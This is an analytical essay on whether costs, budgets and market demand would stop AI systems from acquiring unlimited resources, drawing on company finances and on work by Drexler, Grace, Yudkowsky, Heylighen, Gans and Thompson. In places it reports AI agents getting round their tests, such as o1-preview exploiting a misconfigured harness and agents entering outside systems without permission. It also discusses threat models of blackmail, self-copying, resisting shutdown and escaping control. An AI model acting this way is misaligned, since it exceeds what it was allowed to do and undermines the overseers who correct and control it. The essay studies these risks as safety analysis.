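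Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, which would draw about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Running at full power all year, the machines would use 43.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, this would cost $2.6 billion a year, about a quarter of the contract's yearly average. If the price of electricity doubled, the whole service would cost about a quarter more, which would hardly stop a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Physical supply is the tighter constraint, because a data centre can't run without a power connection, even if the company would pay more for electricity.

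The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, considers which limits would remain with far better technology. He imagines firms run by superintelligent systems that can substitute almost any material for another if they have enough energy, so every shortage becomes a shortage of energy. Even with unlimited fusion power, energy use would have a ceiling, because all the energy people use ends up as heat, which warms the planet. The rare elements in computing hardware might also keep intelligent machines few and expensive. Pueyo doubts that this would stop them from becoming more capable. He compares them to ecosystems that have reached the limits of their environment, which often stop producing more living matter while species that process more information gradually replace the others.

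A limit on the total number of machines offers less protection than it seems to, because the premise about large resources holds only if a catastrophe takes more than anyone can obtain, and a few very capable machines might be enough. Pueyo also expects a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency per unit leads to so many more units that total resource use rises. Physical limits would stop such an economy only after it had disrupted the natural world.

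AI developers have found it easier to raise capital than to obtain chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's construction plans as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing, even though the largest developers plan to spend far more than their current profits.

### Developers' accounts

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and then postponed it, so the most detailed figures on its finances come from a company presentation that the *Financial Times* saw in September. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the company expects to burn through $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. It forecasts that revenue will rise from $36 billion to $350 billion a year over the same period, a growth rate of about 76 per cent a year.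 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the breakdown:

| OpenAI's forecast, 2026 to 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 |
| Computing and infrastructure | −856 |
| Other spending | −262 |
| Cash flow | −278 |

Computing alone would cost OpenAI slightly more than everything its customers pay. These projections are unaudited, and OpenAI declined to comment on them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). They are also sensitive to small errors. If revenue were 10 per cent lower and spending stayed the same, the company would burn $362 billion. Its own forecast in May was $305 billion.

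Anthropic's figures are firmer because it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and American rules require such a document to include audited annual accounts. The results for 2025 first appeared in a draft that Reuters saw. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times that of 2024, and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The operating loss was more than $8 billion. Epoch AI had earlier estimated total expenses at $9.7 billion, using press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections. Part of the gap may come from costs that the projections excluded by definition, such as wear on equipment.

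Anthropic's net losses are much larger but less informative. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Khaleej Times, most of it came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. If investors lend a company $100 million on these terms and its shares then triple in value, the bonds are worth about $300 million. The company records the extra $200 million as a loss, although it has paid out no money. According to Business Today, a similar charge of roughly $34 billion accounts for most of the $42 billion net loss in 2025. Both losses were so large largely because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

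In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) goes further and calls the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But cash flow can look better than profit when customers pay in advance or when a company rents equipment instead of buying it. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, up from $518 billion in the draft. That is almost 25 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. The payments are spread over many years, so the company can meet them if it keeps growing quickly, but Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

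A developer can also lose money every year while each of its models earns back more than it cost. Suppose a developer makes one model a year, and each costs 3.5 times as much to develop as the last, in line with the trend in training costs. Suppose also that each model earns twice its cost in the following year, a figure invented for this example. Each year the developer would then earn twice what the last model cost, but spend 3.5 times that amount on the next one.

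| Year | Income from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1.00bn | −$1.00bn |
| 2 | $2.00bn | $3.50bn | −$1.50bn |
| 3 | $7.00bn | $12.25bn | −$5.25bn |
| 4 | $24.50bn | 0 | +$24.50bn |

The losses grow until the developer stops, and it ends with an overall profit of $16.75 billion. That outcome depends almost entirely on the last model. If the last model earns less than $7.75 billion, the series loses money overall, even though both earlier models doubled their investment. Nobody could tell from the year 3 accounts which of these will happen. Present losses are therefore weak evidence for the premise that more optimisation costs more than it returns, and the success of earlier models is weak evidence against it.

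Some of the money also comes from AI companies' own suppliers. When Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. A supplier that helps fund its customer's purchases can expect to get much of the money back as sales, so its investment is weaker evidence than an outsider's of what final users will pay.

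Developers have run up operating losses in the billions and kept building more powerful systems, because investors expect later profits to cover those losses. High costs alone therefore don't stop development, which refutes one simple version of the argument from cost. But investors' expectations can be wrong, and they can change quickly. Khaleej Times reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026, during a wider sell-off by people who doubted that data centres and chips would pay for themselves soon.

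Today's AI revenue comes from chatbots, coding tools and similar services, which customers buy for particular jobs. Its growth shows that many people will pay for more capable AI, but no company has yet sold the services of an unlimited optimiser, so there are no financial records showing whether one would be profitable. If investors lost patience, developers would order fewer chips and train fewer large models. Existing chips and models would still work, and someone could buy them cheaply from a bankrupt owner.

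## Whether buyers would want AI with unlimited goals

Customers pay for AI by the job, and one premise of the argument from cost is that they want only that job done. This is true of many purchases, but such limited demand protects people only if the systems that deliver bounded results also have bounded goals. Buyers see the result and the bill, and usually know little about what the system would do with more power.

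### Services that finish the job

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the fullest account of a market in bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from how developers work today, building AI systems to perform tasks that people want done. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it too. The outcome is what he calls comprehensive AI services, a network of systems that can together do almost anything, including developing new services as needed. The network as a whole would be superintelligent, though no single system in it would need broad goals of its own.

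In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler described today's systems as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The definition of an AI service on the discussion forum LessWrong adds bounded results, and contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals without a time limit. Workshop slides from the Future of Humanity Institute (2019), which published Drexler's report, list resources and autonomy as an agent's default goals, whereas a service's default goal is to complete its task.

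Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that might reach a superintelligent level. A translation program benefits from knowing a lot about the world, but it produces only text in another language. He also claims that strong optimisation can be a strong constraint. Suppose a developer optimises the program for accuracy, speed and low electricity use per page. Any part of it that plans how to obtain more processors uses electricity without improving a translation, so pressure to cut costs would tend to remove that part and make the system less resource-hungry.

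Optimising an AI for its test score can remove a habit of seeking resources only where the habit doesn't improve the score. A translation program doesn't score higher on its tests by breaking into another computer. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test in which better internet access was useful, so optimising for the score could strengthen the habit.

The services model also requires people to divide work into separate tasks. An architect can hand over the stress calculations for a building, but someone has to keep the whole building in mind while changing each part. If an AI does that too, it is acting as a planner. And a system that learned by acting freely in a simulated world doesn't acquire narrow goals just because its developer rents it out by the hour. Drexler himself expects AI services to make dangerous agents easier to build, and he calls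 for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a network of services. But he thinks general-purpose agents offer buyers no compelling advantage, and that competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

### How much goal-directedness pays

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that buyers will pay for some goal-directedness. It lets them state an objective and leave the planning to the system, instead of working out and requesting each step themselves. But in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she doubts that the profitable kind of goal-directedness is the kind that would lead a system to seek control of everything.

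Grace imagines a scale that begins with a thermostat. A more capable device also opens and closes the windows. A system far along the scale keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Systems can be useful without being anywhere near that end. She describes a household robot made of a vast number of if-then rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it would never search for new ways to do it or rebuild itself to tidy more consistently.

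She argues that if the most extreme systems tend to cause disasters, less extreme versions should cause smaller unwelcome surprises, and buyers will avoid them. Her anecdotal evidence is that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. An AI hired to make Walmart profitable might therefore plan and forecast as a good executive does, without developing nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

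Grace expects the market to settle on systems that achieve much of what their users want without side effects that make them not worth having. This resembles the profitable level and has the same weakness. Grace herself says the market would probably choose more goal-directedness than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm. Buyers also react only to the side effects they notice. When setting out the argument she criticises, Grace mentions a system told to maximise revenue, which might enrich its company for a time before it had enough influence to do serious damage. Its owner would have no reason to replace it while it was profitable.

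Buyers can also limit what an agent is able to do. A firm might let an agent prepare payments but require a person to approve any above $1,000. The rule guards against both wrong goals and mistakes, which is why firms apply such rules to their human staff. These limits barely reduce the usefulness of agents with around human ability. An agent that writes software does its job just as well if its only goal is to write good code.

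Limits become less attractive to buyers as systems approach superintelligence. Owners may want these systems to take on broad responsibilities, such as running a company's research, and supervisors will find it harder to tell whether a much cleverer system is respecting its limits. Buyers will therefore probably prefer limited agents most strongly while the agents are least dangerous.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, recommend satisficing as a design principle for AI, by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once, where doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a ring whose inner edge marks the minimum that people need and whose outer edge marks what the planet can bear. A system that managed a city's water this way would supply every household with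 a minimum amount and keep the river above a certain level, but would get no credit for pumping more. They also favour specialised tools over agents that make decisions for people.

These are proposals for changing the market, because O'Neill and colleagues think competition for profit and market share pushes developers the other way. They suggest capping the energy that data centres use and would consider turning the leading AI developers into not-for-profit organisations. If bounded systems need that much help, the premise about buyers poorly describes an unregulated market. However, they give little evidence for their claim that a growth-oriented economy would train AI to pursue endless growth, and a company that wants endless growth can still buy AI for a limited task such as translation.

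### Why developers replace easygoing systems

Gwern, an independent writer, argues that AI agents will out-compete AI tools, which only give advice that a person has to read and act on. If each step of a job needs five minutes of a person's attention, a 200-step job needs almost 17 hours of it. An agent can take the steps itself. It can also choose which data to gather and which experiments to run, so it may learn faster than a system that waits for instructions. Tools and agents might instead specialise. Training on fixed collections of text is a very efficient way to produce intelligence, so large predictive models might do most of the difficult thinking while simpler agents put it to use. But customers who bought this combination would still be buying an agent, even if the predictive model did most of the thinking.

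Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that developers will keep building new systems if the ones they have settle for little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider that a failure and build another, he argues, and if OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue. He points out that some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

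Yudkowsky's evidence is a hacking test that OpenAI gave to o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left the test's control software open to it. After trying to repair the broken program, it started a new copy with a command that printed the hidden text. Yudkowsky attributes this to OpenAI's training, which reinforced chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. This taught the model to notice errors, go back and look for another route, which is as useful in a broken test as in a mathematics problem.

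Yudkowsky compares o1 with Stockfish, a chess program that has no passion for winning but still contests every pawn. Its persistence comes from a general search for winning positions. A version that gave pawns away once victory was certain would be no simpler to build. He concludes that a developer who wants AI to cure cancer will have to build something just as persistent, and that persistence will always be a little more profitable.

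Yudkowsky's argument is strong evidence that easygoing systems will not last, but weaker evidence that buyers' spending will favour systems with unlimited goals. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot gathers money and computing power to win more games, but Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, gathers neither because it chooses only among legal moves. A persistent system starts to seek resources when its available actions include ways to get them, as o1-preview's did. Developers also want systems that persist at the customer's job, and an AI that secretly worked towards something else would fail commercially too if this were discovered.

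### What buyers ask agents to do

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort they save. An agent can therefore find buyers before it is as good as a person. Suppose a manager could spend ten hours finding a supplier $500 cheaper than the one an agent would choose. If her time is worth $60 an hour, delegating saves her $600 of time and costs her $500, so she delegates. Longer jobs save more time, so buyers have a reason to delegate them as agents become more reliable.

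*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. The website accompanies a book warning of human extinction, so it isn't a neutral source on what customers want. But its claim is consistent with Redwood Research's finding that a run costs more than it used to because the model is doing a longer job. Using test results from 2019 to 2025, O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. This measures what models can do, not what customers assign to them, and they caution that the trend may not hold for real-world work.

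A long job can still have an end, so the length of a job is weak evidence of whether buyers want unlimited success. The jobs below differ both in length and in whether they have an end.

| Job | When it is finished | Would the buyer always welcome more of the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a contract | When the text is complete | No |
| Move a company's records to new software | After some days or weeks | No |
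| Run a café at a profit | Never | Yes |
| Trade shares for a hedge fund | Never | Yes |

AI has already been given open-ended jobs on a small scale. The programmer Simon Willison describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in 2026 with an AI in charge, following its AI-run shop in San Francisco. The café's AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocking up. These are experiments, and the café's premises, suppliers and bank balance limit what Mona can do. Such cases may be rare because current models aren't capable enough, rather than because buyers don't want them. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in its office tests, and few owners would hand a business to a system that falls short of that standard.

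The café and the hedge fund still count against the premise that buyers want bounded results, because their owners would accept any amount of profit. Making as much money as possible is an ordinary business goal with no upper limit. The buyer assumes that the system will pursue it in ordinary ways.

### Exactly one million paperclips

A cautious buyer could replace an unlimited goal with a fixed target. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Like his 32-paperclip system, it never stops checking. An economist would naturally fix this by subtracting the cost of checking from what the AI maximises.

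Suppose the owner values the finished batch at $1 million if the count is right and at nothing if it is wrong. The system starts out 99.9 per cent sure that the count is right, and each inspection removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Inspection | Chance of error before it | Chance of error after it | Value of the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.01% | $900 |
| Second | 0.01% | 0.001% | $90 |
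| Third | 0.001% | 0.0001% | $9 |
| Fourth | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | $0.90 |

If P is the probability that the count is right, the original goal is to maximise 1,000,000 × P, and every inspection increases it. With the cost included, the goal becomes:

V = 1,000,000 × P − money spent

If an inspection costs $10, the system carries out two and stops, because the third would add only $9. Even if the price falls a thousandfold, to one cent, it stops after five. In this example, the cost term limits the number of inspections very well.

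Whether this remedy works depends on what counts as money spent. If the system can use the cameras in a neighbour's warehouse without paying, further inspections cost it nothing, and it has a reason to continue for ever. The cost term can also encourage theft. A plan that buys $500 of equipment now scores lower than one that steals the same equipment, whereas the original goal scored the two plans equally. The owner could add a penalty for other people's losses, but would then have to list and price everything that people might lose, and the penalty would not cover anything left off the list.

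*Tools want to become agents* identifies a problem that remains even if the system never takes any resources. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal using only the energy, money and influence they already have. They also have the AI itself, which may be their most effective resource, so the best plan might be to let it act as an agent. A tight budget strengthens this recommendation, because the AI's work costs less than anyone else's.

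A true satisficer avoids the endless inspections, since it accepts any plan that passes its threshold. Yudkowsky replies that building a maximiser also passes the threshold, much as a very lazy person might create energetic servants to save effort. This shows only that a satisficer could build something dangerous. A threshold alone doesn't determine which acceptable plan the system picks, and if it takes the first one it finds, that plan could just as well be harmless. Yudkowsky also expects training to produce goals that cover the whole world, because a goal with limits on space, time and effort needs extra machinery. But Drexler's argument about optimising away unnecessary parts suggests that training for low cost might produce those limits after all.

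### Heylighen and the size of the search

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks that a strict maximiser would be both a bad product and an impossible one. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he writes that evolution gave living things many partial tests of what is good for them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. These tests often conflict, which keeps living things from following any one of them to an extreme. Animals also inherit a drive to survive and compete for resources. He argues that language models have no such drive and take their goals from users.

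In his view, language models learn a rough version of human values from human writing. A model chooses each word by how plausibly it continues the text, and people's values affect what is plausible. If someone asked a very intelligent model to design a system for maximum paperclip production, its plan would involve machines and new materials. It would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if that were technically possible, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

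Heylighen then supposes that a developer forces a model to pursue a single measure regardless of context. The model would lose the flexibility that makes it useful. It would look for loopholes that raise the measure without satisfying the user, and it would discard ideas that don't directly contribute to the measure, including some useful ones. Customers would get a less intelligent product. This argument supports the premise about buyers and is consistent with Grace's expectation that the market will stop well short of strict maximisation.

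His most ambitious claim is that no computer could do the maximising. Take an answer of 500 words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible answers is:

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

That is a one followed by two thousand zeros. Even a chess game with 60 turns and 30 possible moves at each has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The physical world is harder still, because a system that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, hurricanes and sunspots, and how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust. Heylighen concludes that faster computers cannot help, since all the particles in the universe together could not search through so many possibilities.

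With Heylighen's simplified vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many to examine one by one, as with the round trips in the travelling salesman problem. But an AI needs only a plan that works to be dangerous, and a good approximate search can find one. Stockfish, for example, beats every human chess player without examining all the possible games. Language models already write 500-word answers. With Heylighen's vocabulary, a model that chooses one word at a time scores 10,000 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 5 million in all. Writing a hundred drafts and keeping the best takes 500 million scores and improves the result, though the model has still examined almost none of the possible answers.

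Heylighen himself describes such shortcuts, including rules of thumb and hill-climbing, which means repeatedly taking whichever next step looks like an improvement. Grace agrees that no real system can maximise exactly, but she argues that people can't either and are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. For example, a mining company can dig up a valley without first listing every obstacle.

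Heylighen's remaining argument is that any practical search has to discard most plans without examining them, and that if a model's values lead it to discard the plans people would find monstrous, this shortcut makes it safer. But he accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and he relies on further training to prevent this. Rewarding a model for results also favours whatever works, even if a human writer would have found it implausible, as with the route o1-preview took through its broken test.

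Heylighen expects customers' choices to make AI submissive, because developers select systems for usefulness. Yudkowsky expects the same commercial selection to make AI relentless. Both could be right, since a submissive system that will do anything to please its user can be ruthless towards everyone else.

### How extreme is too extreme

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, when universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, researchers publish more papers of lower quality. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate an extinction-level version of the law, in which a system that pursued almost any goal far enough would wipe out humanity. They take no position on whether this version is true.

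The argument they examine for it has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an imperfect goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource. Third, people need those surroundings to survive. Fourth, a powerful enough system can get round any restrictions. They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, build a second robot without those orders, or persuade somebody to act for it.

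Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version of the law because it applies only in the limit of extreme optimisation, which may be unachievable in practice. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation causes a disaster and how that amount depends on the goal. Anyone who argues that cost will stop buyers before the dangerous level needs the quantitative version. Heylighen and Grace give good reasons to think that no buyer will ever go as far as a near-perfect maximiser, which would be enough to avoid disaster if only such a maximiser could cause one. But if a few thousand copies of a talented and unscrupulous planner could also cause one, a buyer might pass the dangerous level while pursuing an ordinary business goal.

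Goodhart's law can take effect at quite moderate levels of optimisation. Suppose a call centre tells its AI to handle as many calls as possible, and n calls an hour are worth 20n − n² dollars, because rushed customers leave. Ten calls an hour are worth $100, twenty are worth nothing, and thirty lose $300, yet the measured result improves throughout. A manager will slow the system down if they hear the complaints, but not if they see only the number of calls. The turning point depends on how quickly the hidden harm grows, so nobody can work it out from the measure alone.

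The calculation may be impossible for extinction. Kovarik and colleagues list the features that a model of the problem must have. It can't reduce what people care about to simple labels such as "help" and "harm", the system must be able to dismantle almost anything, and extinction must be a possible outcome. The system must also have at least one realistic way round restrictions, such as other agents to influence or the ability to copy itself. Experts would then have to find near-optimal strategies in this model and prove that they were near-optimal. Each feature makes the proof harder, and running an experiment instead might require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, even if it is real.

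The o1-preview model and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got round the boundaries of their tests, though both were far from extreme optimisers. Getting round weak restrictions therefore doesn't require the extreme optimisation that the weak version of the argument assumes, but neither incident shows how much more it would take to cause a catastrophe.

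## Whether the owner's budget limits what the system takes

A budget is another limit that a capable system might bypass. An owner who spends $10,000 a month on computing decides what that money buys, but not what the system acquires in other ways.

Resources that the system takes without paying can even increase the owner's profit. Suppose a firm gains 200 × √C dollars from C units of computing, and each unit costs a dollar. Its most profitable purchase is 10,000 units, which bring in $20,000 and leave a profit of $10,000. If the system then uses another 90,000 units that belong to other people, the gain rises to about $63,000 while the bill stays at $10,000, so the profit rises to about $53,000. An owner who looks only at the accounts might then order a second system.

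### When a loss comes to light

The argument from cost works only if the owner notices a loss in time to shut the system down. But a loss is a weak warning sign in an industry where investors keep funding developers that lose billions.

In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had entered outside computer systems without permission during research or testing, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June, and that the company took almost three months to notify the government. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs without causing harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had switched off some safeguards.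 These agents used systems nobody had bought for them, so a budget did not limit them. But they were trying to complete assigned tasks, and none of the reports describes an agent building up a lasting stock of resources.

The faster a system's holdings grow, the more a three-month delay matters. If its acquired computing doubled every week, the system would have about 8,000 times as much after 13 weeks. If it doubled once a year, the system would have only 19 per cent more after the same period, and the owner would have plenty of time to react.

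An owner may also keep a loss-making system for ordinary business reasons. If a company has built its ordering, payroll and deliveries around a system that would cost $50 million to replace, keeping it at a loss of $1 million a month is cheaper for the first four years.

### Chances to intervene

A popular argument against worrying about superintelligence is that people will have several chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this argument out formally and calls these chances checkpoints. People can decide not to build the system. If they build it, they can keep control of the energy and chips it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, and switch it off if it becomes a threat. In one version of the argument, a superintelligence would want to preserve people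 because it depended on them for electricity and hardware, much as people depend on the plants that produce oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence would work. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, or find unknown security flaws in important networks. It could keep copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would disrupt all of society.

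Much of this follows from the definition of a superintelligence, so it is less convincing for a system that has only just become dangerous. Such a system might be a brilliant trader and still need an electrician when a transformer fails. As long as it depends on people, it has a reason to cooperate, whatever its goals. The owner could therefore infer little from its good behaviour during that period about what it will do once it can manage without her.

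Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a system is the more promising checkpoint, but stopping a dangerous system there requires people to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate in not building it. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition gives them a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined. The owner's budget has the most influence at this checkpoint, because a system can't acquire anything before it is built.

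### When taking pays for the system

The system has costs of its own, and these might limit what it takes even if the owner's costs do not. The economist Joshua Gans models them in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from what economists call a jungle economy, in which the strong can take everything from the weak and nobody enforces property rights. People stand in a line ordered by strength, from s = 0 for the weakest to s = 1 for the strongest, and the person at s owns f(s). A system with strength y can take the holdings of everyone weaker. It starts with no strength at all, and reaching strength y has a cost, c(y), which it pays out of what it takes. Its net gain is:

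net gain = ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up the holdings of everyone from the weakest person to the person at y. One more step of strength brings in f(y), the holdings of the next person in line, and costs an extra c′(y). The system stops where the two are equal, for the same reason that the workshop owner stops at 2,000 boxes. If f(s) is larger than c′(s) at every step, the system never reaches such a point, so it takes everything. Gans adds that if the cost of a step rises at least as fast as the holdings do, only the last step needs checking, since the gap can only shrink.

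Suppose everyone owns the same amount, the total is 1, and c(y) = k·y²/2. The marginal gain is 1 and the marginal cost is k·y, so the system stops at y = 1/k, or takes everything if k is 1 or less.

| k | Share taken | Cost of the power | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At k = 2, taking everything would cost as much as it brought in, so the system stops at half. This does limit what it takes, but the weaker half of humanity still loses all it owned. If better technology halves the cost of power, k falls to 1 and the other half loses everything too.

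How much the system takes also depends on how wealth is distributed. At k = 1.5, the system takes two thirds of the wealth when everyone owns the same amount. If the strongest people also own the most, with f(s) = 2s, the total is still 1, but each step now brings in 2y and costs 1.5y, so the system has a reason to continue until it has taken everything.

The system also has to pay for each step with what it took in earlier ones, so it must take enough from weaker people to buy power over stronger ones. This implies that taking the weakest person's holdings costs it nothing. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect a system to begin by persuading people or trading services with them. If the first step costs money, a system that owns nothing cannot start on its own, though its owner's budget might pay for that step without her knowing. A tight budget can therefore prevent or delay the start,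 but it makes no difference once the system can pay for the next step with what it has taken.

Gans assumes that people cannot join forces. If they could, the system would have to be stronger than a whole alliance before it could rob any of its members, so its first steps would take far more resources. He also considers the resources needed to use what the system takes. A system that can make paperclips only from steel has no use for a forest. It can spend resources on research into other materials, and it stops when one more unit of research makes only one more unit of material usable. The forest could therefore be safe if this research required many resources, even if gaining power required few.

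### Why a paperclip system might refuse a helper

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* finds that a paperclip maximiser would choose to stay weak, but this finding depends on two assumptions. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that have specialised goals of their own. The second is that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power.

Suppose the paperclip system switches on such a helper. The helper's goal is power, so it spends everything it can get on gaining more of it. It soon becomes stronger than the paperclip system and takes that system's steel, and paperclip production stops. The paperclip system foresees this and leaves the helper switched off. It does switch on research helpers, because they remain weak and it can withhold resources from them. Without power, the paperclip system has to get its materials by voluntary trade,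 and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make people worse off.

A clever system might try to design a helper that gathers power and hands it over. Gans thinks this would fail because the helper could never be certain that it had gathered enough, so it would keep gathering more. Bostrom's system never stops counting its million paperclips for the same reason: it can never be certain of the total. But Gans accepts that his result fails if a system can improve itself while keeping its original goal. He leaves open whether a system can do this, and describes the paper more as a set of conditions that might give some assurance than as a call for complacency.

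There are good reasons to doubt those conditions. A system can get stronger by running more copies of itself, which would have the same goal of making paperclips. It may also pass on its goal more easily than people can pass on theirs, because its goal is already in software, and nobody has managed to write human values as a computer program. Having the goal in software helps only if it sits in a separate part that the system can copy into a different design. In a neural network, the goal may be spread over billions of parameters along with everything else the network has learned.

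Nor does the system need to be confident that a helper will stay loyal. Suppose it can make a billion (10⁹) paperclips safely in its factory, or 10²⁰ with a loyal and powerful helper, and that it ends up with none if the helper turns on it. If p is the chance of loyalty, a system that maximises the expected number of paperclips switches the helper on whenever:

p × 10²⁰ > 10⁹

The paperclip system would gamble on a new AI if the chance of success were more than one in a hundred billion. A person who was unsure whether a new AI shared human values could leave the problem to other people, who would have broadly similar values. The paperclip system can't do this because nobody else shares its goal. If the gamble fails, people are no safer, because they then face a system that pursues power instead of paperclips. A system that valued each additional paperclip less than the last would be more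 cautious.

In a later essay, Gans gives a different reason for optimism. He argues that AI's value to people is why they are not slowing its development, so they would not threaten a superintelligence they found valuable. It would then have no need to kill them in self-defence unless it first lost its economic value to them.

This fits badly with the argument from cost, according to which an extreme optimiser would lose money and its owner would switch it off. By Gans's own reasoning, the threat of being switched off would give the system a motive to attack. Owners may also want to replace a profitable system with a better one, as AI developers regularly do, and the old system might resist that as much as any other shutdown. Self-defence is also only one possible motive, since a system that needs land for factories has a reason to take it even from people who would never have threatened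 it.

### When a stronger system would trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers a harder case than Gans does, in which a superintelligence is strong enough to control any helpers it creates. The superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. Thompson asks when it would trade for the zinc and when it would choose predation (taking resources by force or theft).

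Thompson begins with a government that can punish the system, for instance by cutting its electricity. The threat works only if people would carry it out. If a theft does $5 million of harm, and recovering the zinc and punishing the system costs $2 million, they will do it, so the system buys its zinc. If recovery and punishment cost $8 million, people are better off accepting the loss, and the system predicts this and steals. Thompson then drops the assumption that people can punish the system and looks for other restraints.

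One is competition between superintelligences of similar strength. Each controls its own territory, and people who lose too much can move to another. A system that takes everything gets S in the first year, but only s in each later year, because some of the producers have left. If it takes a moderate amount, T, they stay and it gets T every year. The choice depends on the system's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next year's resources compared with this year's. Moderation is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The system therefore chooses moderation if:

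δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, it needs a discount factor of at least two thirds.

| Discount factor | Value of taking 40 every year | Value of taking 100, then 10 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

This protection also requires a rival that takes less, and people must be able to move to it with enough of their productive capacity. A zinc miner, for example, can't take the mine along. If the superintelligences agree to take the same amount, people gain nothing by moving.

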